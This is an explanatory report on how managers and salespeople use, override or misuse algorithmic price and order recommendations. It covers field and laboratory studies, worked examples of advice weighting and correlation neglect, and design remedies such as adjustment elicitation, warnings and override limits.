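In an experiment over eight working days, salespeople entered a price for each order and then, for a random 60 per cent or so of quotes, saw their own model's price. Average profit per item was $105.11 when they saw it and $94.16 when they didn't, a gain of about 11 per cent, because customers accepted more of the quotes. Salespeople moved their price towards the model's in only 19 per cent of the cases where they saw it, compared with 14 per cent of the cases where they didn't. Part of the gain came from steadier pricing, because salespeople tended to charge less after a day when customers had accepted many quotes, and the recommendations removed most of this effect.

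Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer then used a model of customer demand to simulate other arrangements on 11,621 later quotes. If the models had priced every quote, expected profit would have been 4.9 per cent higher than with the salespeople's prices. The researchers also trained a program to predict, from the features of each order, whether the salesperson or her model would earn more. It sent 68 per cent of quotes to the models and the rest to salespeople, and expected profit rose by 7.8 per cent. People did better on unusual orders, such as those with several items or with very high or low weights or costs. A salesperson can learn more about an unusual order by talking to the customer, which is not true of erratic demand.

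The 7.8 per cent figure comes from a simulation, and the demand model can't fully account for what the salesperson heard on the phone, such as a customer's need for the metal by Friday. The experiment provides weak evidence that such information matters. When the model recommended a lower price and the salesperson raised hers instead, customers accepted 52 per cent of the quotes, against 26 per cent for similar changes in the control group. But there were only about 40 such cases in each group, and salespeople chose when to go against the model.

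Sorting cases in advance takes less of people's time than Zalando's filter, since they never look at the routine quotes. But it only works if the firm's records show which cases are unusual. A fashion item that is about to go out of style looks like any other in the data, so a retailer needs to let managers pick it out themselves.

### Overriding a price and having to approve it

At Zalando the algorithm's price takes effect unless somebody changes it. In many small hotels the price stays the same until the manager acts, which is a much more expensive way to keep managers in control. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2026), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 14 months of prices from nine European hotels, most of them at resorts. A pricing company's algorithm recommended a price for each room and arrival date, and the manager could accept it with one click or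 type in another.

The recommended price for a given room and date changed about once a week, but managers updated the price only about once every 35 days. When they did, they copied the recommendation about 84 per cent of the time. The hotels are mostly family businesses with around 50 rooms, and pricing is a small part of the manager's week.

Garcia and colleagues used an economic model to estimate how much the hotels lost by charging the wrong price. The managers' updates reduced that loss by only 1 to 2 per cent compared with never changing prices. Letting the algorithm set prices would have reduced it by 4 to 36 per cent, depending on the hotel. About 80 per cent of that improvement came from changing prices more often. No hotel handed over its prices to test these estimates, though they take into account that automation would lose the manager's private information. The model suggests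 that this information can be very precise but that managers rarely take the time to use it.

Requiring approval also seems to distort the advice. The pricing company's reputation depends on the hotels' revenue, so it wants managers to act, and a recommendation far from the current price is more likely to get their attention. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the recommendations exaggerate changes by about a fifth. If the best price rose from 100 to 110 euros, the algorithm would recommend 112. When managers typed in their own price, they made only about 72 per cent of the recommended change, so they seem to allow for the exaggeration.

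So a hotel could keep the manager's right to override but stop requiring her to approve every change. Some pricing companies already offer a similar arrangement, in which the algorithm changes prices within an agreed range and needs approval only outside it. Managers may resist, since *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) describes owners and managers of holiday lets as reluctant to hand over pricing completely. The right to override may help persuade them, since participants in a laboratory experiment, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), used a pricing algorithm more when they could overrule it.

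*Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (2024) reports on a pharmacy chain that gave store managers full control over prices so that they could use their local knowledge. After about two months, the managers began to change prices, mostly by raising those of expensive drugs, and the chain lost significant sales and revenue. The effect was strongest among less experienced managers and in stores with little competition.

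The managers may have been right even though they lost revenue. In Zalando's pilot, higher prices cut revenue by 60 per cent and raised profit, and raising the jacket from 40 euros back to 50 does the same on a smaller scale. But the chain's laboratory follow-up makes it more likely that the managers were mistaken. Participants also set prices too high, and raised them further when they had to click to see how demand would respond. Practice and immediate feedback reduced the bias.

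Pharmacy managers raised prices too much, while Zara's managers cut them too much. A firm could be more suspicious of upward changes to demand forecasts than of downward ones, but price changes in either direction can be mistakes. A filter on predicted profit works for both increases and cuts.

### What the algorithm learns from an override

An override also changes the data from which the algorithm learns. If Zalando always charges 50 euros for the jacket, it never sees how many would sell at 40. A manager's discount supplies that information even when it loses money. Chen, Cohen, Miao and Wang built a theoretical model of this, summarized in *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) from CRA, the consulting firm where Cohen works. In the model, overrides are valuable early on because they improve what the algorithm learns, and later mainly when they correct its errors. People and the algorithm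 together can earn more than either alone, but only if the manager's judgment is different enough to add information and not so biased that it loses more money than the information is worth.

Overrides can also mislead the algorithm. Suppose a manager cuts the price of a fan because she expects a heatwave, and sales triple. An algorithm with data only on prices and sales will overestimate how sensitive shoppers are to the price of fans, and next month it will discount them too heavily. The firm therefore has to record which prices people set and why, and ideally give the algorithm the weather forecast as well.

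A filter that blocks every unpromising override would cut off this supply of data, and the firm would never find out how many good overrides it was rejecting. Letting through a random share of these, perhaps one in twenty, would help with both problems. The share could be higher for new products, where the algorithm has the least information and the car-parts merchants knew the most, and lower for products with a long sales record at several prices.

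## Why do people often make poor use of good recommendations?

The car-parts merchants who overruled a stocking tool lost money for their firm, even though accepting its recommendations would have taken no effort. Laboratory experiments often give a similar result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but the result depended on the task and on whether the person or the AI was better alone.

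To compare results across tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that one group scored 2.3 points lower than the other. Combinations of people and algorithms scored higher than people alone, with a g of 0.64. The table compares the combinations with whichever did better alone, people or algorithms.

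| Experiments | Combination against the better of person or AI alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All 370 results | −0.23 |
| Choosing among a set of options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content, such as text | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

Only 34 results came from creative tasks, so the size of the gain on those tasks is uncertain, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was significant. Setting orders, prices and work schedules mostly resembles the decision tasks. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final choice, as a store manager does with a recommended order.

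The pool included three experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same screen and an AI with the same accuracy in each. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. On photographs of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

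### What later work has added

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents find, read and code the studies, and update the results as new papers appear. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI were 0.53 above people alone but 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone. Removing outliers reduced the loss to 0.20. Only 171 of the results measured the AI alone, so more than nine in ten can't show whether adding people improved on it.

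Combinations of people and AI did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, as they did in the image experiments. That comparison is exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports more encouraging results. People who worked interactively with an AI scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher on average than people working alone. The paper calls this gain synergy, although it is measured only against people working alone. But people also gained from a weak model that scored below the typical person, and on questions the AI could not solve by itself, so some of the gain must be complementarity. In a second dataset, where the AI gave advice without any interaction, teams gained nothing on the questions the AI got wrong. Most ordering systems give advice in this one-way manner.

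The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 pool. The typical study had one session of about 30 decisions and no practice, and only 10 of the 74 papers told people which answers had been right. When people received both this feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, combinations were about 0.30 above the better of the person or the AI alone, though the margin of error included zero. With explanations but no feedback, they were 0.31 below it. No study randomly varied whether people got feedback, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

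Store managers see sales every day, so they get far more feedback than most participants did. The laboratory average may therefore understate how well managers use recommendations when ordering. But daily sales are noisy, and Berger and colleagues point out that people learn poorly from noisy or delayed feedback.

### Losing trust after a visible mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies in which participants watched forecasts being made by a statistical model, a person, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the model forecast were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster after seeing them make the same mistake.

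Even a very good algorithm makes plenty of mistakes for a manager to notice. Suppose her forecast errors have a standard deviation of 30 units and the algorithm's have a standard deviation of 10. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, her forecast will still be closer on about one day in five, so she can truthfully say that she beats the system about once a week. Some apparent mistakes are also intended. The newsvendor store does best when it runs out in one period out of three, so a manager who treats every empty shelf as a failure of the algorithm will lose faith in it even when it is working correctly.

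People don't distrust algorithms from the start, though. In the six experiments in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people without special expertise followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants, in which people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a person and the task didn't call for personal treatment, as in predicting sales. So a manager is probably willing to try a forecasting system at first, and loses trust in it later because she remembers its mistakes. Firms can reduce this problem by letting people adjust the output a little, the remedy that *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* tested.

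People can also underuse good recommendations because they trust their own judgment too much, which is easy to mistake for distrust of the algorithm. Overconfidence was the main reason the fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues made too little use of confident AI ratings. Showing managers the algorithm's track record addresses only distrust, so a manager who overrates her own forecasts also needs to see her own record beside it.

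### Splitting the difference

A manager can trust an algorithm reasonably well and still use it badly if she averages its prediction with her own using the same weights every time, whether or not she knows something the algorithm doesn't. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) call this naïve advice-weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*.

Suppose average demand is 100 units and the algorithm forecasts 100. On an ordinary day the manager has a feeling, with no information behind it, that demand will be 90, and she settles on 95. On the day of the festival she correctly expects 130, but the algorithm has no data on the festival and forecasts 100, so she settles on 115. She adjusted too much on the ordinary day, when she should have accepted 100, and too little on the festival day, when she should have raised the forecast to 130.

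In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products while they could see the algorithm's predictions. Their behaviour largely matched this account, and it raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tested transparency as a remedy by showing participants which information the algorithm used, but not how it turned that information into a prediction. This cut the error by 25 per cent. The list helps because the manager can see whether the algorithm already uses what she knows. She should adjust for the festival if the list includes past sales, season and promotions but no local events, and leave the forecast alone if it includes an events calendar. She might not learn this from an explanation of the algorithm's inner workings.

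In a third experiment, researchers steered participants away from averaging and asked them to use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. This cut the error by 34 per cent. All of these experiments were online tasks in which the researchers controlled who knew what. A store manager also has to judge whether her private information is useful, and the planners in the 2025 pool of forecasting studies seemed to respond to many cues that weren't useful.

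### How much weight a second opinion deserves

Averaging sounds like a safe compromise, but it can be expensive when one forecast is much better than the other. Take the manager with a typical error of 30 and the algorithm with a typical error of 10, and assume that their errors are independent and that neither is biased. The best weight on the algorithm depends on the squares of the errors:

best weight on the algorithm = 30² / (30² + 10²) = 900 / 1,000 = 0.9.

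If w is the weight on the algorithm, the typical error of the mixture is the square root of w² × 10² + (1 − w)² × 30².

| How the manager uses the two forecasts | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Her own forecast only | 30 |
| Simple average | 15.8 |
| Two thirds on the algorithm | 12.0 |
| The algorithm's forecast only | 10 |
| Nine tenths on the algorithm | 9.5 |

With perfect weights, she improves on the algorithm by only half a unit. With a simple average, she does almost six units worse than the algorithm. She still does much better than she would have alone, so she may well feel that the system is helping her. To beat the algorithm, she must give her own forecast a weight below 0.2, which is twice the best weight. The same factor of two applied to planners' adjustments.

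The arithmetic may also explain the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. Suppose a manager always gives her own forecast a weight of 0.7. If her typical error is 15 and the algorithm's is 25, the mixture has an error of 12.9, which beats both. If the errors are swapped, the mixture has an error of 18.1, which is worse than the algorithm's 15. The same habit therefore produces a gain when the person is better and a loss when the AI is better, even if she has no idea when to trust herself. This can only be part of the explanation, because most of the pooled experiments asked people to choose among options, where nobody can literally average two answers.

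A firm can avoid the problem by weighting the human and algorithmic judgments itself. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that combined more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than either kind alone, because people and machines made different errors that cancelled out. Nobody had to decide how much to trust the machine. For forecasts, a firm would estimate the weights from its own records and ask people only for their own forecasts.

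### Counting the same information twice

The errors of a manager and an algorithm are rarely independent, since both usually look at the same sales history. Suppose her typical error is 20, the algorithm's is 10, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The best weight on her forecast is then

(10² − 0.5 × 20 × 10) / (10² + 20² − 2 × 0.5 × 20 × 10) = 0 / 300 = 0.

Her forecast has some value on its own but adds nothing to the algorithm's. If she overlooks the correlation, she treats her forecast as independent evidence and gives it a weight of 0.2. She would expect the typical error to fall to 8.9, but it rises to about 10.6, so the firm would have done better with the algorithm alone.

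Radiologists seem to make a mistake economists call correlation neglect, which is treating overlapping information as if it were independent. In a 2023 working paper (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own information and failed to allow for the overlap between the two. Unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, the best design gives most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

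Amin and colleagues turn correlation neglect into a rule for choosing between the person, the AI and the two together. Their model treats information as a large number of small clues of equal quality. The person sees some of them, the AI sees some, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. They measure ability by precision, which is one divided by the squared error, so an AI with half the person's typical error has four times her precision. A firm that has recorded both sets of forecasts can estimate the overlap as

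overlap = correlation of the errors × (AI's typical error / person's typical error) = 0.5 × 10 / 20 = 0.25.

In this example the AI has four times as many clues as the manager, including all of hers, so the best weight for her to put on her own judgment is zero.

If nobody has any prior idea of what demand will be, the model gives a simple threshold. The AI alone beats the person with the AI once its precision, as a multiple of hers, exceeds

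(1 + √(1 + 8 × overlap)) / (4 × overlap),

which is about 2.7 when the overlap is 0.25. The algorithm here is at 4, so the firm should automate. If the manager's typical error stays at 20 and the overlap at 0.25, the pair is best as long as the algorithm's typical error is above about 12.

The thresholds shift when everybody starts with some common knowledge, such as the usual level of demand. The next table assumes that this knowledge is as informative as what the person sees for herself, and it gives the AI's precision as a multiple of the person's.

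| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Never | Below 2.6 | Above 2.6 |
| 0.45 | Never | Below 1.5 | Above 1.5 |
| 0.67 | Below 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.1 | Above 1.1 |
| 0.85 | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When the overlap is below 0.5, even a weak AI helps, because most of what it contributes is new to the person. Above 0.5, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, because she treats its agreement as independent confirmation. In this version of the model, once the overlap passes 0.75, any AI good enough to improve her decisions would do at least as well without her.

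A person who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse with the AI than without it, or worse than the AI alone. The thresholds for automation therefore exist only because people make mistakes in using the advice. If people keep making those mistakes while the AI improves, the AI alone will eventually do best at every level of overlap.

Improving the AI can also change the overlap, depending on where the improvement comes from. Amin and colleagues show that the overlap stays roughly constant when a better model draws more clues from the same sources. But if a retailer adds a calendar of local events to its forecasting system, it gives the algorithm information managers already had. The forecast improves, and managers who keep adding 30 units for the festival do more harm than before. The paper recommends training AI systems to predict what people miss. However, the paper's model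 is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured the overlap across different kinds of work, so its thresholds are more useful for deciding what a firm should measure than as cut-offs to copy.

### Too little attention and too little time

Weighing a recommendation takes effort, and managers can only give so much. The planners at the British retailer had about 22 seconds for each forecast in a 40-hour week. That is too little time to check what a forecast already includes, so a fixed habit such as splitting the difference is a natural shortcut.

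Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) modelled a person making decisions with a machine's help. They used rational inattention, an economic theory in which people look into a question only as far as the answer is worth the mental effort. In their model, the machine gives the person accurate but sometimes incomplete information, which takes her no effort to get. This always makes her decisions more accurate overall, but it can make some kinds of error more common. It can also make her work harder when she is already short of time or handling several tasks.

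A tool can reduce a planner's errors while introducing costlier ones and making her work harder. Suppose a planner receives 100 unusually large orders, of which 20 are justified. She has no time to investigate, so she rejects them all and gets 20 wrong. The firm then gives her a tool that correctly rules out 70 of the 80 unjustified orders but can't judge the rest. If she approves the remaining 30, she gets only 10 wrong, but she now sends 10 oversized orders to suppliers where before she sent none. If the product is fresh fish, these may cost more than the 20 missed orders did. She also has more reason to study each order, because approving all 30 without looking is right only 67 per cent of the time, whereas rejecting all 100 was right 80 per cent of the time.

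Time pressure also changes how often people follow advice. In a laboratory experiment on service work, Snyder, Keppler and Leider found that participants were more willing to use an algorithm's advice when customers were arriving faster. This helps if the algorithm is better than the person, since busy people make fewer needless changes. But a store is busiest when something unusual is happening, which is also when the manager is most likely to know something the algorithm doesn't. She may accept the recommended 109 units on the morning of the festival, then spend a quiet Tuesday adjusting orders that were fine. A firm that measures adherence in a calm month will therefore learn little about what its managers do in a busy one.

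### Blame for rejecting the advice

A manager may accept a recommendation she believes is wrong because she would be blamed if she rejected it and the order turned out to be poor. If she follows it instead, she can blame the algorithm for a poor order. Nikpayam and colleagues have studied how blame for rejecting AI advice affects decision-makers.

Raising the festival order gains the firm 49 or loses it 35, so the change pays on average when she is more than about 42 per cent sure of her tip. If a failed override also brings her a reprimand that she dislikes as much as a loss of 35, a failed change is as bad for her as losing 70. She will then raise the order only when she is more than 70 / (70 + 49), or about 59 per cent, sure. The firm therefore loses expected profit when she is between about 42 and 59 per cent sure.

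She will therefore keep quiet about every tip she is between 42 and 59 per cent sure of. At 50 per cent, her silence loses the firm an average of 7 on the order. This loss is hard to see in the firm's records, because the overrides she does make will succeed more often than before. A firm that judged its managers by how often their overrides worked would conclude that the reprimands had improved their judgment.

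## How can the interaction be designed so that people add more than they take away?

Managers waste good recommendations by averaging them with their own judgment out of habit, counting the same information twice or keeping quiet for fear of blame. A firm can make these mistakes less likely at four points: before the algorithm runs, inside the algorithm, at the moment of decision, and in training. Researchers have proposed designs for each but have tested few of them in working businesses.

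| Where it acts | Design | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the recommendation | Ask people only for the adjustment their news implies | Theory and laboratory experiments |
| In the algorithm | Predict which instructions workers will ignore | Randomised field experiment in warehouses |
| In the algorithm | Allow for people who follow only some of the advice | Theory and simulations |
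| In the algorithm | Advise on what people don't already know | Theory and an online experiment |
| At the moment of decision | Warn people when a prediction is unreliable | Online experiments |
| At the moment of decision | Flag a decision without recommending an answer | Experiment with chess players |
| At the moment of decision | Let people set limits on the output | Theory |
| At the moment of decision | Let people change the output slightly | Behavioural experiments |
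| In training | Teach simple tips | Experiment with a kitchen game |
| In training | Teach people how to work with AI | Field experiment on writing documents |

### Asking for the adjustment instead of a forecast

The manager who knows about the festival can tell the system that she expects demand of 130, or that it should add 30 to its own forecast. To arrive at 130, she also has to estimate ordinary demand from the season and recent sales. The algorithm does this better, and any error in her estimate carries into the 130.

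Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) call the 30 units a private information adjustment in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*. They prove that when people make random errors, asking for the adjustment gives a more accurate final prediction than asking for a full forecast. Without random errors, the two questions would work equally well.

Suppose local news typically moves demand up or down by 15 units a day. The manager's typical error is 15 units when she judges ordinary demand and 5 when she judges the effect of the news. If she gives a full forecast, the firm can subtract the algorithm's forecast to infer her adjustment for the news, but the result has a typical error of √(15² + 5²) = 15.8. If she gives only the adjustment, the error is 5. The firm should give her adjustment a weight of 15² / (15² + 15.8²), or 0.47, in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

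Without her input, the news leaves a prediction error of 15 units. Asking her for a full forecast cuts the error to 10.9, and asking her for an adjustment cuts it to 4.7. If she judged the news as erratically as she judges ordinary demand, the errors would be 12.2 and 10.6. This matches the theory, in which the advantage of asking for an adjustment grows as people make larger errors in using public data and shrinks as they make larger errors in using their own information. Experiments with students and online workers supported both predictions.

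The manager can answer the question well only if she knows which inputs the algorithm already uses, so the firm should show her a list of them, as in the transparency experiment. Nobody seems to have compared the two questions in a working business. In the car-parts experiment, merchants raised profit by changing forecasts, but the firm didn't vary how it asked for their views.

### Predicting which instructions workers will ignore

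At Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, warehouse workers follow an algorithm's instructions on which box to use for an order and how to pack it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, for two reasons. Sometimes the worker had better information. The algorithm didn't account for some items folding or compressing, so a worker might see that an order would fit in a smaller box. In other cases the instructions were too complicated, and the worker couldn't or wouldn't follow them exactly and took a larger box.

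A firm's response should depend on why workers deviate from the algorithm's instructions. When they have better information, the firm should add it to the algorithm, for example by recording which items fold. When they find the instructions too complicated, the algorithm's choice of box may be right, but the firm gains nothing from an instruction that nobody follows.

Sun and colleagues built an algorithm that deals with the second problem. It uses machine learning to predict which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box, and changes the instructions for those packages in advance. The researchers randomly assigned orders to this algorithm or the original one. The test covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages in August and September 2018, according to another abstract of the same paper (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022). For the targeted packages, workers switched to a larger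 box 23.8 per cent of the time with the new algorithm and 29.5 per cent with the old one. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5 per cent.

A simple calculation shows which packages are worth targeting. Say a worker loses 20 seconds if he tries the small box, gives up and fetches the larger one, and that the extra cardboard costs as much as 5 seconds of his time. If the algorithm prescribes the larger box, the extra cost is always equivalent to 5 seconds. If it prescribes the small box, the extra cost is zero when the worker uses it and 25 seconds when he switches. The larger box is therefore the better instruction when he would switch more than 5 / 25 = 20 per cent of the time, even though every item would fit in the small one.

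This is the best field evidence for any of these designs, because Alibaba randomised real orders in warehouses operating normally. The gain was modest, and about four fifths of the switching remained. The result applies more to instructions that are hard to carry out than to recommended orders or prices, which a manager can accept with a click.

### Allowing for people who follow only some of the advice

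Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, ask what an algorithm should recommend given that people will ignore some of its recommendations. In their model, at each step a person follows the advice with probability θ (the adherence level) and otherwise does what she usually does.

This makes no difference to a one-off decision, where the best order is still the best one to recommend. It matters when one decision sets up the next. Suppose a store's usual salmon order earns 100 a week. A larger order, followed by a price cut on Thursday, would earn 110. But the manager never cuts prices of her own accord, and the larger order without the price cut earns only 60. If the algorithm recommends the better plan, the store earns on average

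100 + θ × (50θ − 40).

| How often she follows advice (θ) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average profit | 100 | 94 | 92 | 94 | 100 | 110 |

The algorithm should recommend the manager's usual order unless she follows its advice more than 80 per cent of the time. The firm would also lose money if it persuaded a manager who ignores the advice completely to follow it 40 per cent of the time. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example the break-even point is 95 per cent, and they prove that the loss from ignoring partial adherence has no upper limit. Real adherence can be far lower, and they note that the car-parts merchants who could overrule the stocking tool did so 71 per cent of the time.

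Finding the best advice for a given adherence level is no harder than solving an ordinary planning problem of this kind. The best advice changes only at certain thresholds of θ, such as 80 per cent in the salmon example, so a firm needs only a rough estimate of adherence unless the true level is close to a threshold.

The evidence comes from proofs and simulations. The main weakness is that the model doesn't account for why people deviate from the algorithm's advice. A manager who rejects the advice because of a festival is using information the algorithm lacks, but the model treats this as a lapse into habit. It therefore suits firms whose managers deviate out of habit, and would undervalue managers who deviate because they have such information.

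*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to chess. A strong program picks the move that is best if the player also finds the best moves afterwards, so recommending that move to a weaker player can make her do worse.

### Advising on what people don't already know

Advice can also be more useful to a manager when it is wrong more often. Suppose the system has weather data but no schedule of matches at the football ground next door. On ten warm Saturdays, an extra case of ice cream sells on all four match days but on only two of the other six. Based on the weather alone, the system's most accurate advice is to stock the extra case, which is right six times out of ten.

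The manager orders the extra case on match days whatever the system recommends, and follows its advice on other days. If the system recommends against the extra case on every warm Saturday, the store orders correctly on all four match days and four of the other six, or eight days out of ten. The advice alone would be right on only four of the ten, but it helps because it is chosen to suit the days when she follows it.

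The design depends on her relying on her own judgment on match days. If she deferred to the system on half of them, the store's decisions would be right six times out of ten, no better than with the ordinary advice. If she deferred more often, the results would be worse.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this idea online with 1,083 people. Each made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. Participants knew the applicant's role, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60 per cent of the sales applicants and 40 per cent of the communications applicants. Someone making perfect use of either piece of information alone would have been right 76 per cent of the time.

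| Advice | Correct decisions | Decisions that went against the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Best prediction for all applicants | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Best prediction for non-engineers | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Best prediction for all, silent on some types | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Best prediction for non-engineers, silent on some types | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The designs in the second and third rows gave different advice on only one of the five personality types. Most applicants of that type were good, but most of the non-engineers among them were not. Participants mostly knew to hire engineers anyway, so advice based on the non-engineers was more useful to them. They also went against this advice more often than against the ordinary kind. The design with the highest adherence was the worst of the four.

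Simplicity also mattered. A perfectly rational participant would have done best with the design in the last row, making only one mistake in 25 decisions. Real participants did no better with it than with the simpler advice for non-engineers. Of the 961 people who received advice, 376 misunderstood at least one thing about how their algorithm worked. The results were stronger among those who understood it and mostly disappeared among those who didn't.

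Unlike the researchers here, a firm usually won't know what its managers know. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest starting from records of what people decided without advice and how those decisions turned out. The algorithm can then learn where people tend to go wrong and recommend something else in those cases. This is a practical way to follow Amin and colleagues' suggestion that AI should predict what people miss. The approach assumes that people are more likely to take advice when they would otherwise have made a mistake, which isn't always true. An overconfident manager may be least willing to take advice on the decisions she usually gets wrong.

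### Warnings and signals

Forecasts are least reliable on days unlike any in the training data. If a store's records include no day hotter than 33 degrees, the forecast for a day of 38 degrees is largely a guess, and the manager should be more willing to make a large change to it than to an ordinary forecast. DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues found in *Warnings and Endorsements* that people adjust forecasts for typical and unusual cases by similar amounts. In an online experiment, people who saw a mixture of the two made predictions 143 to 176 per cent further from the best possible prediction than people who saw only one kind.

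In a second experiment, participants saw a warning when the inputs were outside the normal range, an endorsement when they were typical, or both messages. Warnings cut the distance from the best prediction by 35 per cent on average, endorsements by 28 per cent, and both together by 49 per cent. If these reductions also applied in the first experiment, people who saw both messages would still be 24 to 41 per cent further from the best prediction than people who see only one kind of case. A third experiment found that the messages still helped when some cases were only slightly outside the range of the training data.

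Such messages are easy to produce because the system only has to compare today's inputs with past ones. But they can't account for information the system doesn't have, so it would still label its forecast reliable on the day of the festival. The message should therefore describe only the inputs the system checked. If it says "The weather and recent sales are typical", she can still adjust for the festival, whereas "this forecast is reliable" could discourage her from making a good change.

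A system can also draw attention to a decision without giving an answer. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment in which Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared this with direct advice. About 300 chess players, 36 of them with master titles, took part from 55 countries and played full games. In some games, the AI showed them the best move at certain critical moments ("action signals"). In others, it told them only that the moment was critical ("attention signals"). In the rest, they had no help.

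Players did better with either signal than with no help. Action signals led to better moves at the critical moments, but players then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed, probably because they hadn't worked out the new position for themselves. Attention signals improved the critical moves less, but players thought harder and also played better afterwards. Attention signals gave expert players more than 70 per cent of the benefit of action signals, but gave weaker players less.

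In a store, an attention signal might tell the manager that yoghurt sales have halved since yesterday, while an action signal would tell her to order 20 fewer. If the fridge has broken down, the attention signal is more useful, because the fall in sales doesn't reflect demand and she will go and look. But attention signals take time to act on, and planners with 22 seconds for each forecast can investigate only a few. The firm should therefore keep these signals for decisions where a mistake would be expensive and someone on site could find out more. Action signals harmed later moves in chess, but this harm may also be smaller in ordering, because tonight's milk order depends much less on the reasoning behind last night's than a chess move does on the reasoning behind earlier ones.

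### Limits and small changes

Managers can also set limits in advance on what the algorithm may do. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) gives the example of a petrol station where the algorithm recommends $5.10 a gallon. The manager has set a cap of $5.00 because the station around the corner charges $4.80, so the price becomes $5.00. A recommendation of $4.90 would have stood. Zalando's filter works the other way round, using the algorithm's forecast to check people's prices.

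If pricing too high costs about as much as pricing too low, a cap helps when the best price is closer to the cap than to the algorithm's price. Here that means below $5.05. The manager can be wrong about the exact price and still improve on the algorithm's, as long as the algorithm's price is far enough above the best one.

Chen and colleagues prove that such limits usually don't help if the algorithm has plenty of data and keeps getting better as it sees more. They find three exceptions:

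- **Missing competitors.** If the pricing system can't see what nearby stations charge, matching a rival's lower price can improve on its recommendation.
- **The wrong model.** If the algorithm assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and it doesn't, a manager who simply remembers which price earned the most can do better.
- **Bad data.** Suppose a store sells 100 bottles a week but someone records 1,000 one week by mistake. The four-week average jumps to 325. If the manager has capped orders at 150, the store has far fewer bottles left over.

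These results are theoretical, and they depend on somebody setting sensible limits. Setting a cap takes much less time than checking every order, since one limit can cover thousands. But a cap also blocks good decisions, and a store that caps orders at 150 will run short if demand rises to 200. A firm could have the system flag orders that reach the limit so that a person can check whether the increase in demand is real.

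In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were less averse to using an algorithm when they could change its output slightly. The value of allowing this depends on how much the changes worsen the results and how many more people use the algorithm.

In the newsvendor store, letting the manager move the algorithm's order of 109 by up to 5 units lowers expected profit on an ordinary day by at most about 1.5, from 356. If she ignores the algorithm and orders her usual 90, expected profit is only 336. So even if she always makes the worst change allowed, average profit is no lower as long as the freedom to adjust leads her to use the algorithm on 76 orders in a hundred instead of 70.

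The same limit is too tight for the festival, because adding 5 units to the order gains only about 15 of the 49 that her information is worth. A firm could let managers make small changes freely and ask for a reason, such as "street festival", for larger ones. It would then benefit from wider use of the algorithm without losing what managers know.

### Tips and training

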